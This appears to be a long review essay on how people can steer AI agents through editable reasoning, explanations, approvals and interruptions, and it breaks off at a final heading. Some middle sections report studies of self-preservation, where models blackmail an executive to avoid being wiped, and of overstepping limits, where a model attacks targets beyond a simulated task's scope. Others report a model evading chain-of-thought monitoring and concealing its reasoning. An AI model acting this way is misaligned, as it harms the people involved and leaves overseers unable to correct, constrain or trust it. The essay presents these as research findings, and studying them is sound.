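Hippo uses GPT-4o to sort DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought by topic into a tree of short passages. GPT-4o also marks places where the user could supply missing information. In a question about spring travel, for example, the chain of thought might mention budget-friendly options when the user hasn't given a budget, so Hippo pauses there and asks for it. An early version paused at every passage, which demanded too much attention, so the later one asks only at the marked places and skips questions that nearly repeat earlier ones.

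The user can answer or skip a question, and can edit, delete, add or regenerate any passage. DeepSeek-R1 then writes an answer from the revised text. When the user points at a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights passages in the tree that are similar in meaning. Those passages may not have caused the model to write the sentence.

Pang and colleagues tested Hippo with 16 regular chatbot users, 11 of whom said they rarely or never read a model's reasoning. Each person worked on two personal dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money but resent help. They used Hippo for one dilemma and a baseline that showed the reasoning as ordinary text for the other. People could edit the reasoning in both, which made the comparison fairer than one with an ordinary chatbot.

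| Average rating out of 7 | Baseline | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | .003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | .004 |
| Helpful layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | .009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | .012 |
| Confidence in own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | .049 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | .135 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | .147 |
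| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | .267 |
| Likely future use | 4.00 | 5.25 | .089 |

People felt more in control with Hippo and more aware of what the model had assumed. The study made nine comparisons, so some could look significant by chance. A strict correction would require p to be below about .0056 (.05 ÷ 9), and only the first two results meet that standard. The gain in awareness is therefore less certain than the gain in control. The dilemmas also had no right answers, so the study can't show whether anyone made better decisions.

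People could edit the text in both versions, so the ability to edit can't explain why they felt more in control with Hippo. Hippo's questions probably mattered a good deal. Everybody responded to them, but people rarely changed the tree unless Hippo asked them something. With the baseline, only four people added their own experiences or opinions. One participant said of the baseline, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." This fits the plan mode study by Kumar and colleagues, in which people answered most of the agent's questions but seldom edited the plan.

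One participant answered a question by describing how a friend manipulated her, and the final advice included a way to respond. But questions can also be badly chosen. When a neuroscientist later used Hippo to ask how the brain stores memories, Hippo paused where the model was uncertain about a biological mechanism. He didn't feel like giving input there because the point didn't confuse him. Another user thought a model that needed to check with her so often couldn't be very good.

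Some people found the reasoning more useful than the answer. One said he didn't need to see the answer to decide, because he had already worked through the considerations. Reading the reasoning could help somebody whose goal is still forming. If the organiser read a branch about what her guests would do all day, she might realise that she wanted them to work together, even before any model had recommended a format.

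Yoo (2025), in *Co-CoT*, proposes a simpler version that runs in an ordinary chat. A long prompt tells the model to number its reasoning steps, ask whether the user wants to change any of them, and wait for confirmation before answering. If the user changes a step, the model rewrites the later steps that depend on it and asks again. The organiser could write "replace step 2 with: 20 people will attend", and the model should then revise the steps about the room and the lunch.

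Yoo's evidence is one sample conversation about how language models can treat minority dialects fairly. When the user revises step 4, the model rewrites steps 5 to 9, but when the user later expands step 7, the model prints only a new step 7. No separate software checks which steps depend on which, so the user relies on the model to decide what to rewrite. Yoo reports no user study or measurements. Hippo's results suggest that a general offer to edit may get little response, and that a specific question such as "Will 200 people attend?" would work better.

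### Explanations that raise trust without improving judgement

Giving people reasons may make them trust an AI system more without helping them notice when it is wrong. In the Hippo study, seven people felt more cautious about the answer after working on the reasoning, but another seven felt less cautious. One of the less cautious people said she trusted the answer to reflect her feedback.

Overreliance means following an AI system when it is wrong. Participants in *Engaging with AI* (2025) tended to accept AI suggestions with little scrutiny, even faulty ones. Explanations don't necessarily help. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) reviews experiments in which most people paid little attention to explanations, and others in which people became overconfident after reading uninformative ones.

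One response is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can follow a recommendation. The software might ask for the user's own answer first, make them wait 30 seconds, or show the explanation without the recommendation. According to Miller, experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and by Gajos and Mamykina found that this slightly reduced overreliance but didn't significantly improve people's performance on the task. Participants also liked it less than the alternatives. The organiser might have to write down how many people she wants before the agent shows its figure. That would take seconds and stop 200 from becoming her starting point.

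### Evidence for and against several options

Miller thinks cognitive forcing doesn't go far enough, because the software still explains only its own recommendation. He proposes "evaluative AI", which lets people pick an option and see the evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending one.

His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It starts with seven possible conditions and highlights the three most likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the tool lists evidence for it, such as the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding, and evidence against it, such as itchiness and an asymmetric shape. The doctor can then examine the other conditions in the same way and make the decision herself.

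Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best quickly chose a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. He doesn't suggest that people should avoid forming an early opinion. The organiser could likewise tell the agent that she favours a workshop and ask what might go wrong. For example, sponsors might withdraw because the audience is too small.

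The method suits the organiser less well than the doctor, because the best event depends partly on what she values, while a patient's condition doesn't depend on what the doctor prefers. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI doesn't help people work out what those affected by a decision care about. If the organiser doesn't know whether she cares more about reaching many people or solving one problem, a list of evidence won't settle the question, though it might make her notice the choice.

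Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was right about half the houses. One group saw its prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels.

| Measure | Prediction and evidence | Evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
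|---|---|---|---|
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Total time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The third group did best on the error score, which rewards people for being confident only when they are right, and took no longer than the others. But people in this group also followed misleading evidence. In a smaller follow-up, the evidence for one expensive house pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium.

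The benefit also depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with people who saw the prediction, people who saw all the evidence were 20.6 percentage points less likely to agree with a wrong prediction, but 6.6 points more likely to reject a right one. Suppose that these rates stay the same for a better model, and that everybody who rejects a wrong prediction finds the right price. If q is the share of predictions that are right, showing all the evidence produces more correct answers only when

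20.6 × (1 − q) > 6.6 × q,

which means when q is below about 0.76. Some people who reject a wrong prediction will choose another wrong price, so the real limit is lower. For a model that is right 95 percent of the time, a plain recommendation could well lead to more correct answers, although its rare mistakes would be more likely to get through.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had no AI help, some got recommendations from an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. The study found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the groups.

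Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people needed before they said yes. If H is the share of real themes that a person accepts and F is the share of false ones, the two measures are

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Somebody who accepts 80 percent of real themes and 20 percent of false ones has a sensitivity of about 1.7 and a threshold of 0, which is neutral. Somebody who accepts 90 percent and 34 percent has about the same sensitivity, but a threshold of −0.43. The second person is about equally good at telling real themes from false ones but says yes more readily, and so makes different mistakes.

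AI recommendations lowered people's thresholds for saying yes by 0.19, or by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because measuring accuracy alone would miss it. But people were very reluctant to say yes without AI help (their estimated threshold was 1.16), so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that does harm depends on which mistake is worse. A forensic analyst who says yes too easily may accuse an innocent person, while an organiser can cancel a provisional room booking.

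People who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer simple recommendations. Miller intends it for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, so the organiser might use it to choose the format of her event, but not for minor decisions such as which napkins to buy.

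### Rationales that are cheap to check

A rationale is more likely to improve someone's judgement if checking it takes much less effort than making the decision again. If the agent writes "I assumed 200 guests because you didn't give a number", the organiser can check that in a second. If it writes "this venue offers the best value for an event of this kind", she would have to call several venues to find out, and she will probably just believe it. As with an agent's requests for approval, a check is worthwhile only if the mistakes it is likely to catch matter more than the time it takes.

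Some evidence suggests that people check when checking is easy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues (2026) asked people without fact-checking expertise to judge claims and an AI system's verdicts on them. Participants could easily open the underlying evidence, and they consistently used it, whatever kind of explanation they received and whether or not the AI was right. They opened it less often when the AI also gave a written explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. A smooth explanation could therefore discourage the check that would reveal a mistake. The study didn't compare easy checks with difficult ones, so it only indirectly supports the argument that people check more when it takes less effort.

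Readers can't tell from the wording of a reason whether it is the real one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how sensible it seems to people, from its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects the way the model reached its answer. The organiser can confirm on the venue's website that the theatre has 200 seats, but she can't find out there whether the agent chose it for that reason.

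A useful rationale for her would start with the unconfirmed assumptions, since she can check those fastest and they are the most likely to be wrong. Next to "200 guests" it would list the venue, the lunch order and the length of the programme as choices that depend on that number. It would link facts such as prices to their sources and keep the rejected options one click away. The agent should ask her directly about the few assumptions that affect most of the plan, because Hippo's users rarely corrected anything until they got a question.

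## Whether editing a stated reason changes the model's decision

An editable rationale gives a person control only if the decision depends on it. Suppose an agent says it chose a lecture theatre because "most of the day is talks". The organiser changes this to "most of the day is group work", and the agent accepts the correction but recommends the same theatre. The theatre may still be the best room for some other reason, or the stated reason may never have affected the choice.

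### Faithful reasons and influential ones

An unfaithful rationale, which misstates how the model reached its decision, can still affect what the model does next, as Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Branches*. For example, the agent might have leaned towards a theatre because the organiser's request contained the word "conference", and only then written the sentence about talks. That sentence would be unfaithful, but if it stays in the context, the agent may later read it and hire microphones for the talks.

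Even a faithful explanation can have no influence on what the agent does. If the agent explains a booking accurately after making it, editing the explanation does not change the booking. To change direction, the organiser needs to edit reasons that influence what the agent does next.

Researchers test whether a stated reason influences a model's decision by changing the text of the model's reasoning and letting it continue. Macar and colleagues call a change on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text itself at that point, and off-policy if the text comes from elsewhere, such as a sentence a person wrote. A user's edits are usually off-policy, because people have little reason to correct a model that was about to write the same thing.

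### Regenerating the reasoning from one sentence

A chain of thought is only one of many that the model might have written for the same prompt. To measure how much one sentence matters, Macar and colleagues keep everything before it and have the model write the rest 100 times. They take the runs in which a sentence with a different meaning appears in that place, and compare their outcomes with the outcomes when the original sentence is present. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of outcomes:

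importance = Σ P′(x) × ln[P′(x) ÷ P(x)]

P(x) is the share of runs that end in outcome x with the original sentence, and P′(x) is the share without it. In this made-up example, the sentence is "200 people will attend" and the outcome is the agent's choice of room.

| Runs | Lecture theatre | Seminar room | Importance of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence | 90% | 10% | |
| Without it, if it matters a lot | 50% | 50% | 0.51 |
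| Without it, if it hardly matters | 88% | 12% | 0.002 |

The measure shows how far the outcomes moved, but not whether they moved in the direction the user wanted.

Macar and colleagues used it on four publicly available reasoning models: two Qwen models, a Nemotron model based on Llama, and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from company emails that it will be wiped at 5 pm and that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 chains of thought from each model that ended in blackmail. Some contained sentences that seem to explain the blackmail, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

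Deleting a sentence doesn't always remove the idea. If the organiser deletes "200 people will attend", the model may write "a typical conference has about 200 guests" three sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore check the later text for similar statements. When they find one, they regenerate the reasoning from that point and check again. The idea's resilience is the number of interventions needed before it stops reappearing. They then recalculate importance using only runs in which the idea never reappeared.

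Every type of sentence seemed about equally important with the simpler measure, but with the stricter one, sentences that set out a plan mattered more than the rest. Sentences about survival had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003, similar to the last row of the table. They were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after one to four interventions. Someone who tried to prevent the blackmail by deleting the most alarming sentence would probably have deleted one that had little effect on the decision.

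Macar and colleagues studied only the text, not the activity inside the models, so they don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation as a factor in such decisions. The scenario is also extreme and very specific.

### Handwritten and resampled insertions

The researchers also tried to prevent harmful decisions by inserting sentences in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, suggested alternatives, asked about consequences, questioned the approach or called for a pause. Some were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many possible next sentences and picked those with the intended meaning.

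| Effect | Handwritten | Resampled |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: the plan shifted right after the insertion | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Blackmail: the next text ignored the insertion | 24.5% | 11.4% |
| Whistleblowing: the plan shifted right after the insertion | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Whistleblowing: the next text ignored the insertion | 14.0% | 7.1% |
| Final decision | Effects mostly near zero | Larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour |

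Handwritten sentences often changed the next part of the reasoning but rarely changed the decision, which could mislead a user. If the organiser inserts "is a theatre really right for this?" and the next sentence is about other rooms, she may conclude that her edit worked, although the model could return to the theatre a paragraph later. Even when an edit changes the plan, the new plan may not be better. In one run, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the model away from the executive's passcode and towards using his affair against him.

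The handwritten sentences were also vague. "Actually, I'm not sure about this" gives the model no new information, whereas the organiser's edit, "20 people will attend", does, so her edit might work better. In mathematics problems, handwritten sentences shifted the plan more often than resampled ones (64.7 against 55.1 percent), and Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics may depend less on context. Correcting a headcount may be more like correcting a sum than persuading a model not to blackmail someone, but they didn't test edits like the organiser's.

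An interface can't solve the problem just by making her edit sound like the model. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent compose insertions with access to the probabilities the model gave to different words, and these still had less effect than resampled sentences. But resampling can only find sentences the model might write. If everything before the edit is written for a conference, the model may never suggest twenty people.

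### Influences that never appear in the text

Some influences on a model's answer are never stated, so there is no sentence to edit. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) had already shown that a hint can change a model's answer without the chain of thought mentioning it. To study how this happens, Macar and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each they found a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

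Macar and colleagues then removed the hint from the question, pasted in the first part of the reasoning the model had written with the hint, and let the model finish. The more of this reasoning they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the bias didn't come from any single sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning", because the hint seems to influence many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all the reasoning they collected, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the model had a hint.

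The same researchers studied hiring decisions by Qwen3-8B, giving it identical résumés under names stereotypically associated with Black women or white men. Models' reasoning almost never mentions such a bias. But the name affected which other points appeared in the reasoning, and on average these points accounted for 77.5 percent of the name's effect on the decision. That estimate was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. A recruiter who corrected each stated reason might reduce the bias a little but would not see that it came from the name.

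If the word "conference" influenced the organiser's agent in this way, it could also have affected the budget, the length of the event and the choice of caterer. Correcting the sentence about the venue, or deleting the word from her request while keeping the reasoning that followed it, would leave any other effects in place.

### Editing one fact in finished reasoning

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested an edit closer to changing 200 to 20. Its agents ran on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and managed a few files, some of them locked. The task was to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. Occasional messages announced that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history.

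The researchers made two copies of a history that differed only in whether one log file was locked, and had the model write its reasoning for each. They then reversed the explicit statements about that lock, changing "locked" to "unlocked" or the reverse, and left the rest of the reasoning alone. Most pairs contained at least one statement they could change.

Neither agent ever moved a locked file when the edited reasoning described it as unlocked. When the edit described an unlocked file as locked, the agents still made 71 of the 72 moves they had made before. The edits did affect the probabilities. For Qwen3-8B, describing a locked file as unlocked made the forbidden move about 67 times as likely on average, but its starting probability was so low that another command remained the most likely, and the agent always chose the most likely command.

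In one failed edit, the reasoning now listed a file called alpha.log as unlocked, but further down it still contained a conclusion the model had drawn from the old premise: "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)". The agent left the file alone, so it seems to have followed that conclusion rather than the edited premise.

Swapping the whole chain of thought had a much larger effect. When the agents received reasoning written for the copy in which the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of its 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of its 104. Neither had moved the locked file with its own reasoning. In a harder version, where the lock changed during the task, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

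Mouseli and Moayedi also found that giving a model correct information helped less than letting it reason. Without any reasoning, 49 percent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locks. An accurate table of every file's state, placed just before the command, reduced this to 32 percent. Letting the model write its own reasoning reduced it to 6 percent. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 40, 16 and 4 percent. The models apparently needed to work out what the facts meant for the next action.

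Outdated notes could cause mistakes. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then a message announced that its lock had changed. When Qwen3-8B had to act without reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 10 cases if the notes had been removed and in 31 if they were still there. Fresh reasoning with the notes still there reduced the mistakes from 31 to 21. Numbering the announcements and explaining that each was a separate event helped further, reducing mistakes from 26 to 13 when the researchers ran both versions together.

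These are small models from one developer in a very simple environment, and larger models may be better at noticing that an edited premise contradicts a later conclusion. But the organiser's rationale has the same structure. If she changes the headcount and leaves "therefore we need the lecture theatre" below it, the agent could still follow the old conclusion.

### Editing a description of internal activity

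Another approach is to change the model's internal activity directly. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) does this with a pair of models called a natural language autoencoder. One model turns a snapshot of a language model's internal activity into a written description, and the other turns a description back into activity. If a person edits the description, the second model reconstructs activity from both the original and edited versions, and the difference between them gives a direction in which to push the language model. Earlier researchers used this method to change a rhyme word the model was planning from "rabbit" to "mouse".

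Vitenko used it to stop a model from checking its work so often. In one solution to a mathematics problem, he picked 35 points where the model was about to express doubt. In the description of each point, he replaced the prediction of what came next with one that the model would continue the solution. He averaged the resulting differences into one fixed direction, then added that direction at paragraph breaks while the model worked on other problems.

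On a standard set of school mathematics questions, the model wrote 45.8 percent less and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. On harder competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points. The method couldn't reliably separate useful checks from useless ones. In one of the 35 cases, the edit also replaced text where the model had just identified a contradiction between its answer and the question.

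Editing a description can strongly change the model's behaviour, but this method makes the model check less everywhere. Vitenko didn't try to change a particular assumption in a particular decision. The descriptions can also be wrong. One quoted a sentence that was close in meaning to the model's reasoning but didn't appear in it. Vitenko also didn't test whether generic handwritten text would have worked as well as edits based on these descriptions.

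### Newer models may reveal less

People can edit only the reasoning they can see. OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how well an observer can detect a model's misbehaviour from signs such as its chain of thought. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced tests for it. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what the reasoning contained.

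According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9 percent of cases when the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had described models' poor control over their reasoning as good news for safety, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

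Astra may also write down less of its reasoning, according to safety researchers quoted in The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Some of its successful attacks in simulated tests contained only commands and no written reasoning. OpenAI found the newer GPT-6.2 Astra even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

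OpenAI based its warning largely on tests in which researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Although the tests concern hidden misbehaviour rather than event planning, they give the organiser two reasons for caution. If a model works out more of its answer without writing it down, she can edit fewer of its reasons. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also write "because twenty people will attend" to match her correction while choosing the room on other grounds.

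A product may also show a summary instead of the raw reasoning, in which case the organiser may edit a sentence that the deciding model never wrote. Her edit changes only the display unless the software passes it back to that model.

### Making an edited reason count

An interface should treat an edited reason as a request to decide again. When the organiser changes 200 to 20, the software can add "Plan for 20 people. This replaces the earlier estimate of 200." to her original request. The model then reads the new figure before it starts reasoning, and she doesn't have to insert a sentence the model didn't write into an argument that was leading to a different conclusion. Mentioning the old figure may also help, since Qwen3-8B made fewer mistakes when its prompt made the order of events clear.

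Some evidence suggests that a clear instruction can constrain a model when recognising a limit in its own reasoning does not. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack targets outside the limits of a simulated cybersecurity task. Financial Express reports that the model often recognised those limits in its reasoning but exceeded them anyway. This behaviour fell substantially when researchers told it that anything not specifically listed was out of bounds. Instructions can still fail, so ordinary software should check whatever it can, such as whether the headcount in the new plan is 20.

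The software should then regenerate the reasoning from before the old assumption first had an effect, which may be well before the sentence she edited. It should remove the old conclusions from the context but keep facts that don't depend on them, such as room prices. Hippo's users felt more in control of the reasoning, but Hippo leaves unedited passages in place, and one of those could contain the old conclusion.

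The interface should then show her which decisions changed. A new rationale alone is weak evidence of a change, because a model can easily write "twenty people" above the same booking. A short list would be more useful: the room changed from the theatre to a seminar room, lunch fell from 200 meals to 20, and the length stayed at two days. The unchanged length may matter most, since it could be left over from the conference.

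For an important choice, she can also test the opposite edit. The software could run the decision five times with "most of the day is talks" and five times with "most of the day is group work", without letting the agent book anything. Repeating the runs matters because one changed result could be luck, as with any rerun. Suppose the agent picks the theatre in all five runs with talks and in none of the five with group work. If the edit made no difference and the agent picked the theatre with probability p each time, the chance of that result would be p⁵ × (1 − p)⁵, which is at most about one in a thousand. She would learn very little if the agent picked the theatre four times with talks and twice with group work.

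Ten extra runs for every line of a plan would be too many, so the organiser could use the test only for the venue. The method of Macar and colleagues needs far more computation, which they name as its main limitation.

If all ten runs choose the theatre, the reason may be irrelevant, or another reason may be enough on its own. For example, the theatre might be the only room free on her dates, so no edit about seating would change the booking. The agent should tell her this so she can change the dates instead.

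## What these features do for human authority

Even if all these features work perfectly, the organiser could still end up with an event she never really chose. She would be able to undo any step, keep both plans, edit any sentence and trust that a corrected reason changes the decision, but being in charge involves several things, and an interface can provide some without the others.

### Four kinds of control

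Researchers usually measure the feeling of control by asking people for ratings. Whether people can change the result depends on the software and on outside conditions, such as whether a venue will refund a deposit. Setting the goal means deciding what the work is for. Being answerable means having to explain what happened and put it right.

The organiser could have followed the conference planning closely and still not have chosen the event's size or format. The agent settled both when it filled the gaps in her request, and none of the options on her screen would change them. It might offer her three lecture theatres, all with about 200 seats, and ask whether lunch should be hot or cold. Every question would be about a conference. She could pick a theatre, move a talk to the morning, rewrite two emails and approve the budget, and she would have good reason to feel in control because the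 agent would do everything she said.

| Kind of control | Before any booking | After the deposit and emails |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control | Yes | Yes, until she wants a workshop |
| Being able to change the result | Yes | Only in part |
| Setting the goal | In part: she chose the subject, but the agent chose the size and format | The same |
| Being answerable | Yes, to whoever pays for the event | Yes, and also to eight speakers and a venue |

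She becomes less able to change the event just as more people can hold her to it. Ratings of how much control people feel can easily miss this. People felt more in control with Microsoft's plan mode and with Pista, but their finished spreadsheets were about as good without these tools, and neither study tested whether people chose their goals more freely.

People can accept a default without losing authority. If the agent had told the user "I assumed 200 people, but this could also be a workshop for 20" and she had kept the 200, the conference would have been her choice. She needs to know that the choice exists and be able to make it easily. She doesn't need to make every choice herself, and few people would want to.

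### How suggestions change what people want

An AI's suggestions can also change a person's opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is good or that it is bad. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word, ignore it or ask for another.

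People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those without help to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of people who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote without help.

Laziness doesn't explain the result. On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and the assistant influenced even people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. Many didn't notice its slant. Only 10 percent of participants whose view the assistant supported said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those whose view it opposed.

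Because Jakesch and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, the suggestions probably caused the difference. But the survey came in the same short session, so it can't show how long the change lasted. The assistant was also far more one-sided than most products, since it kept suggesting arguments for its position even when the writer disagreed. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (2026) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total, whose plans were registered in advance. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position.

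In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They interviewed 19 people straight after a similar writing task, showing each a replay of their session, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared when writers paused for about two seconds, often before they had finished thinking. Writers then spent their effort judging the assistant's ideas instead of finding their own. A topic was more likely to appear in the final essay if the assistant had suggested it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly.

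The writers in this study felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, but the suggestions had already influenced what they wanted to say. This goes further than fixation, because a person who has come to prefer an idea has no reason to look for alternatives.

None of these experiments tested plans. The organiser may know what she wants from an event better than she knows what she thinks about social media. Researchers could ask people to describe their ideal event, show them a draft that assumes either a conference or a workshop, and ask them again a week later.

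### Handing over the judgement

Some people ask an AI system directly what they should value or do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values.

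Under this definition, people can delegate a task or lose a skill without being disempowered. Someone who uses GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars and still control where she goes. But suppose a woman who wants to protect a forest is short of time and asks an AI system to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, she has acted against her values even though she understood the facts and knew what she cared about.

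Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't see people's values or later actions, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. Severe cases of handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, though each still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. With moderate cases included, at least one of the three appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

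Signs that harm had already happened were even rarer. Users had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent of conversations. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

In separate data from users who rated their chats, conversations where these risks were moderate or severe received a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. A company that trains its models on immediate approval could therefore reward the wrong behaviour. The study is limited because Claude itself classified the conversations and Sharma worked for Anthropic at the time, but the company had little to gain from these results.

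The organiser's work is probably closer to the low-risk end. The agent can answer "Which rooms seat twenty people?" without considering her values, but if she asks "What kind of event should I hold?", she is inviting it to decide what matters. A good reply would ask what she wants people to get from the event.

### How often people approve or interrupt

An approval button lets a person stop an action, but people rarely use it that way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of requests for permission to act, but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not a fault in itself. But the difference suggests that people judge plans more carefully than the separate steps.

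To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one ordinary request partway through each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

These figures change the earlier calculation about when an agent should ask. For the irreversible action in that example, a question saved 180 seconds on average if the user caught every mistake. If she catches 13.6 percent, it saves about 24 seconds, which is still more than the 10 seconds she spends answering. If she catches 5 percent, it saves only 9 seconds and isn't worth asking.

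Anthropic's answer is "auto mode", in which a separate AI check reviews each action and blocks those it judges too risky. It blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer. The programmer Simon Willison finds the case against constant approval convincing but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through.

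Auto mode helps the organiser if her agent is about to delete her files. It would be unlikely to stop the agent from booking the 200-seat lecture theatre, because that is a sensible way to carry out a request for a conference. An automatic check can compare an action with what she asked for, but it can't detect that she would ask for something else if she saw the programme.

People who approve automatically may still be paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each step in advance to interrupting when something looked wrong. Experienced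 users may also give the agent harder work, which could explain some of the increase in interruptions.

The largest share of these interruptions, 32 percent, supplied missing technical information or corrected something. Only 5 percent changed the requirements. If that share holds for experienced users, they interrupt to change the requirements in fewer than one turn in 200. Claude Code also stopped on its own, most often to let the user choose between approaches it had proposed.

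Independent data show a similar pattern. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to record their work with coding agents in public projects. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back in another 45.7 percent, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The most common type of user was an "expert nitpicker", who corrected details while keeping the same goal.

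"Mind changers", who changed the goal during a session, accounted for 4.6 percent of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8 percent of the rest. People who hand over all the coding may see less that could change their minds, or may choose tasks they are already sure about. Both figures are probably too low. A language model gave each session a single label, so a session with many corrections and one change of goal could be labeled "nitpicking", and someone with a new goal might start a new session. Still, the figures suggest that most steering in programming concerns how to reach a goal. People planning an event or writing an essay may change direction more often, and comparable data for them would be useful.

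### Meaningful human control

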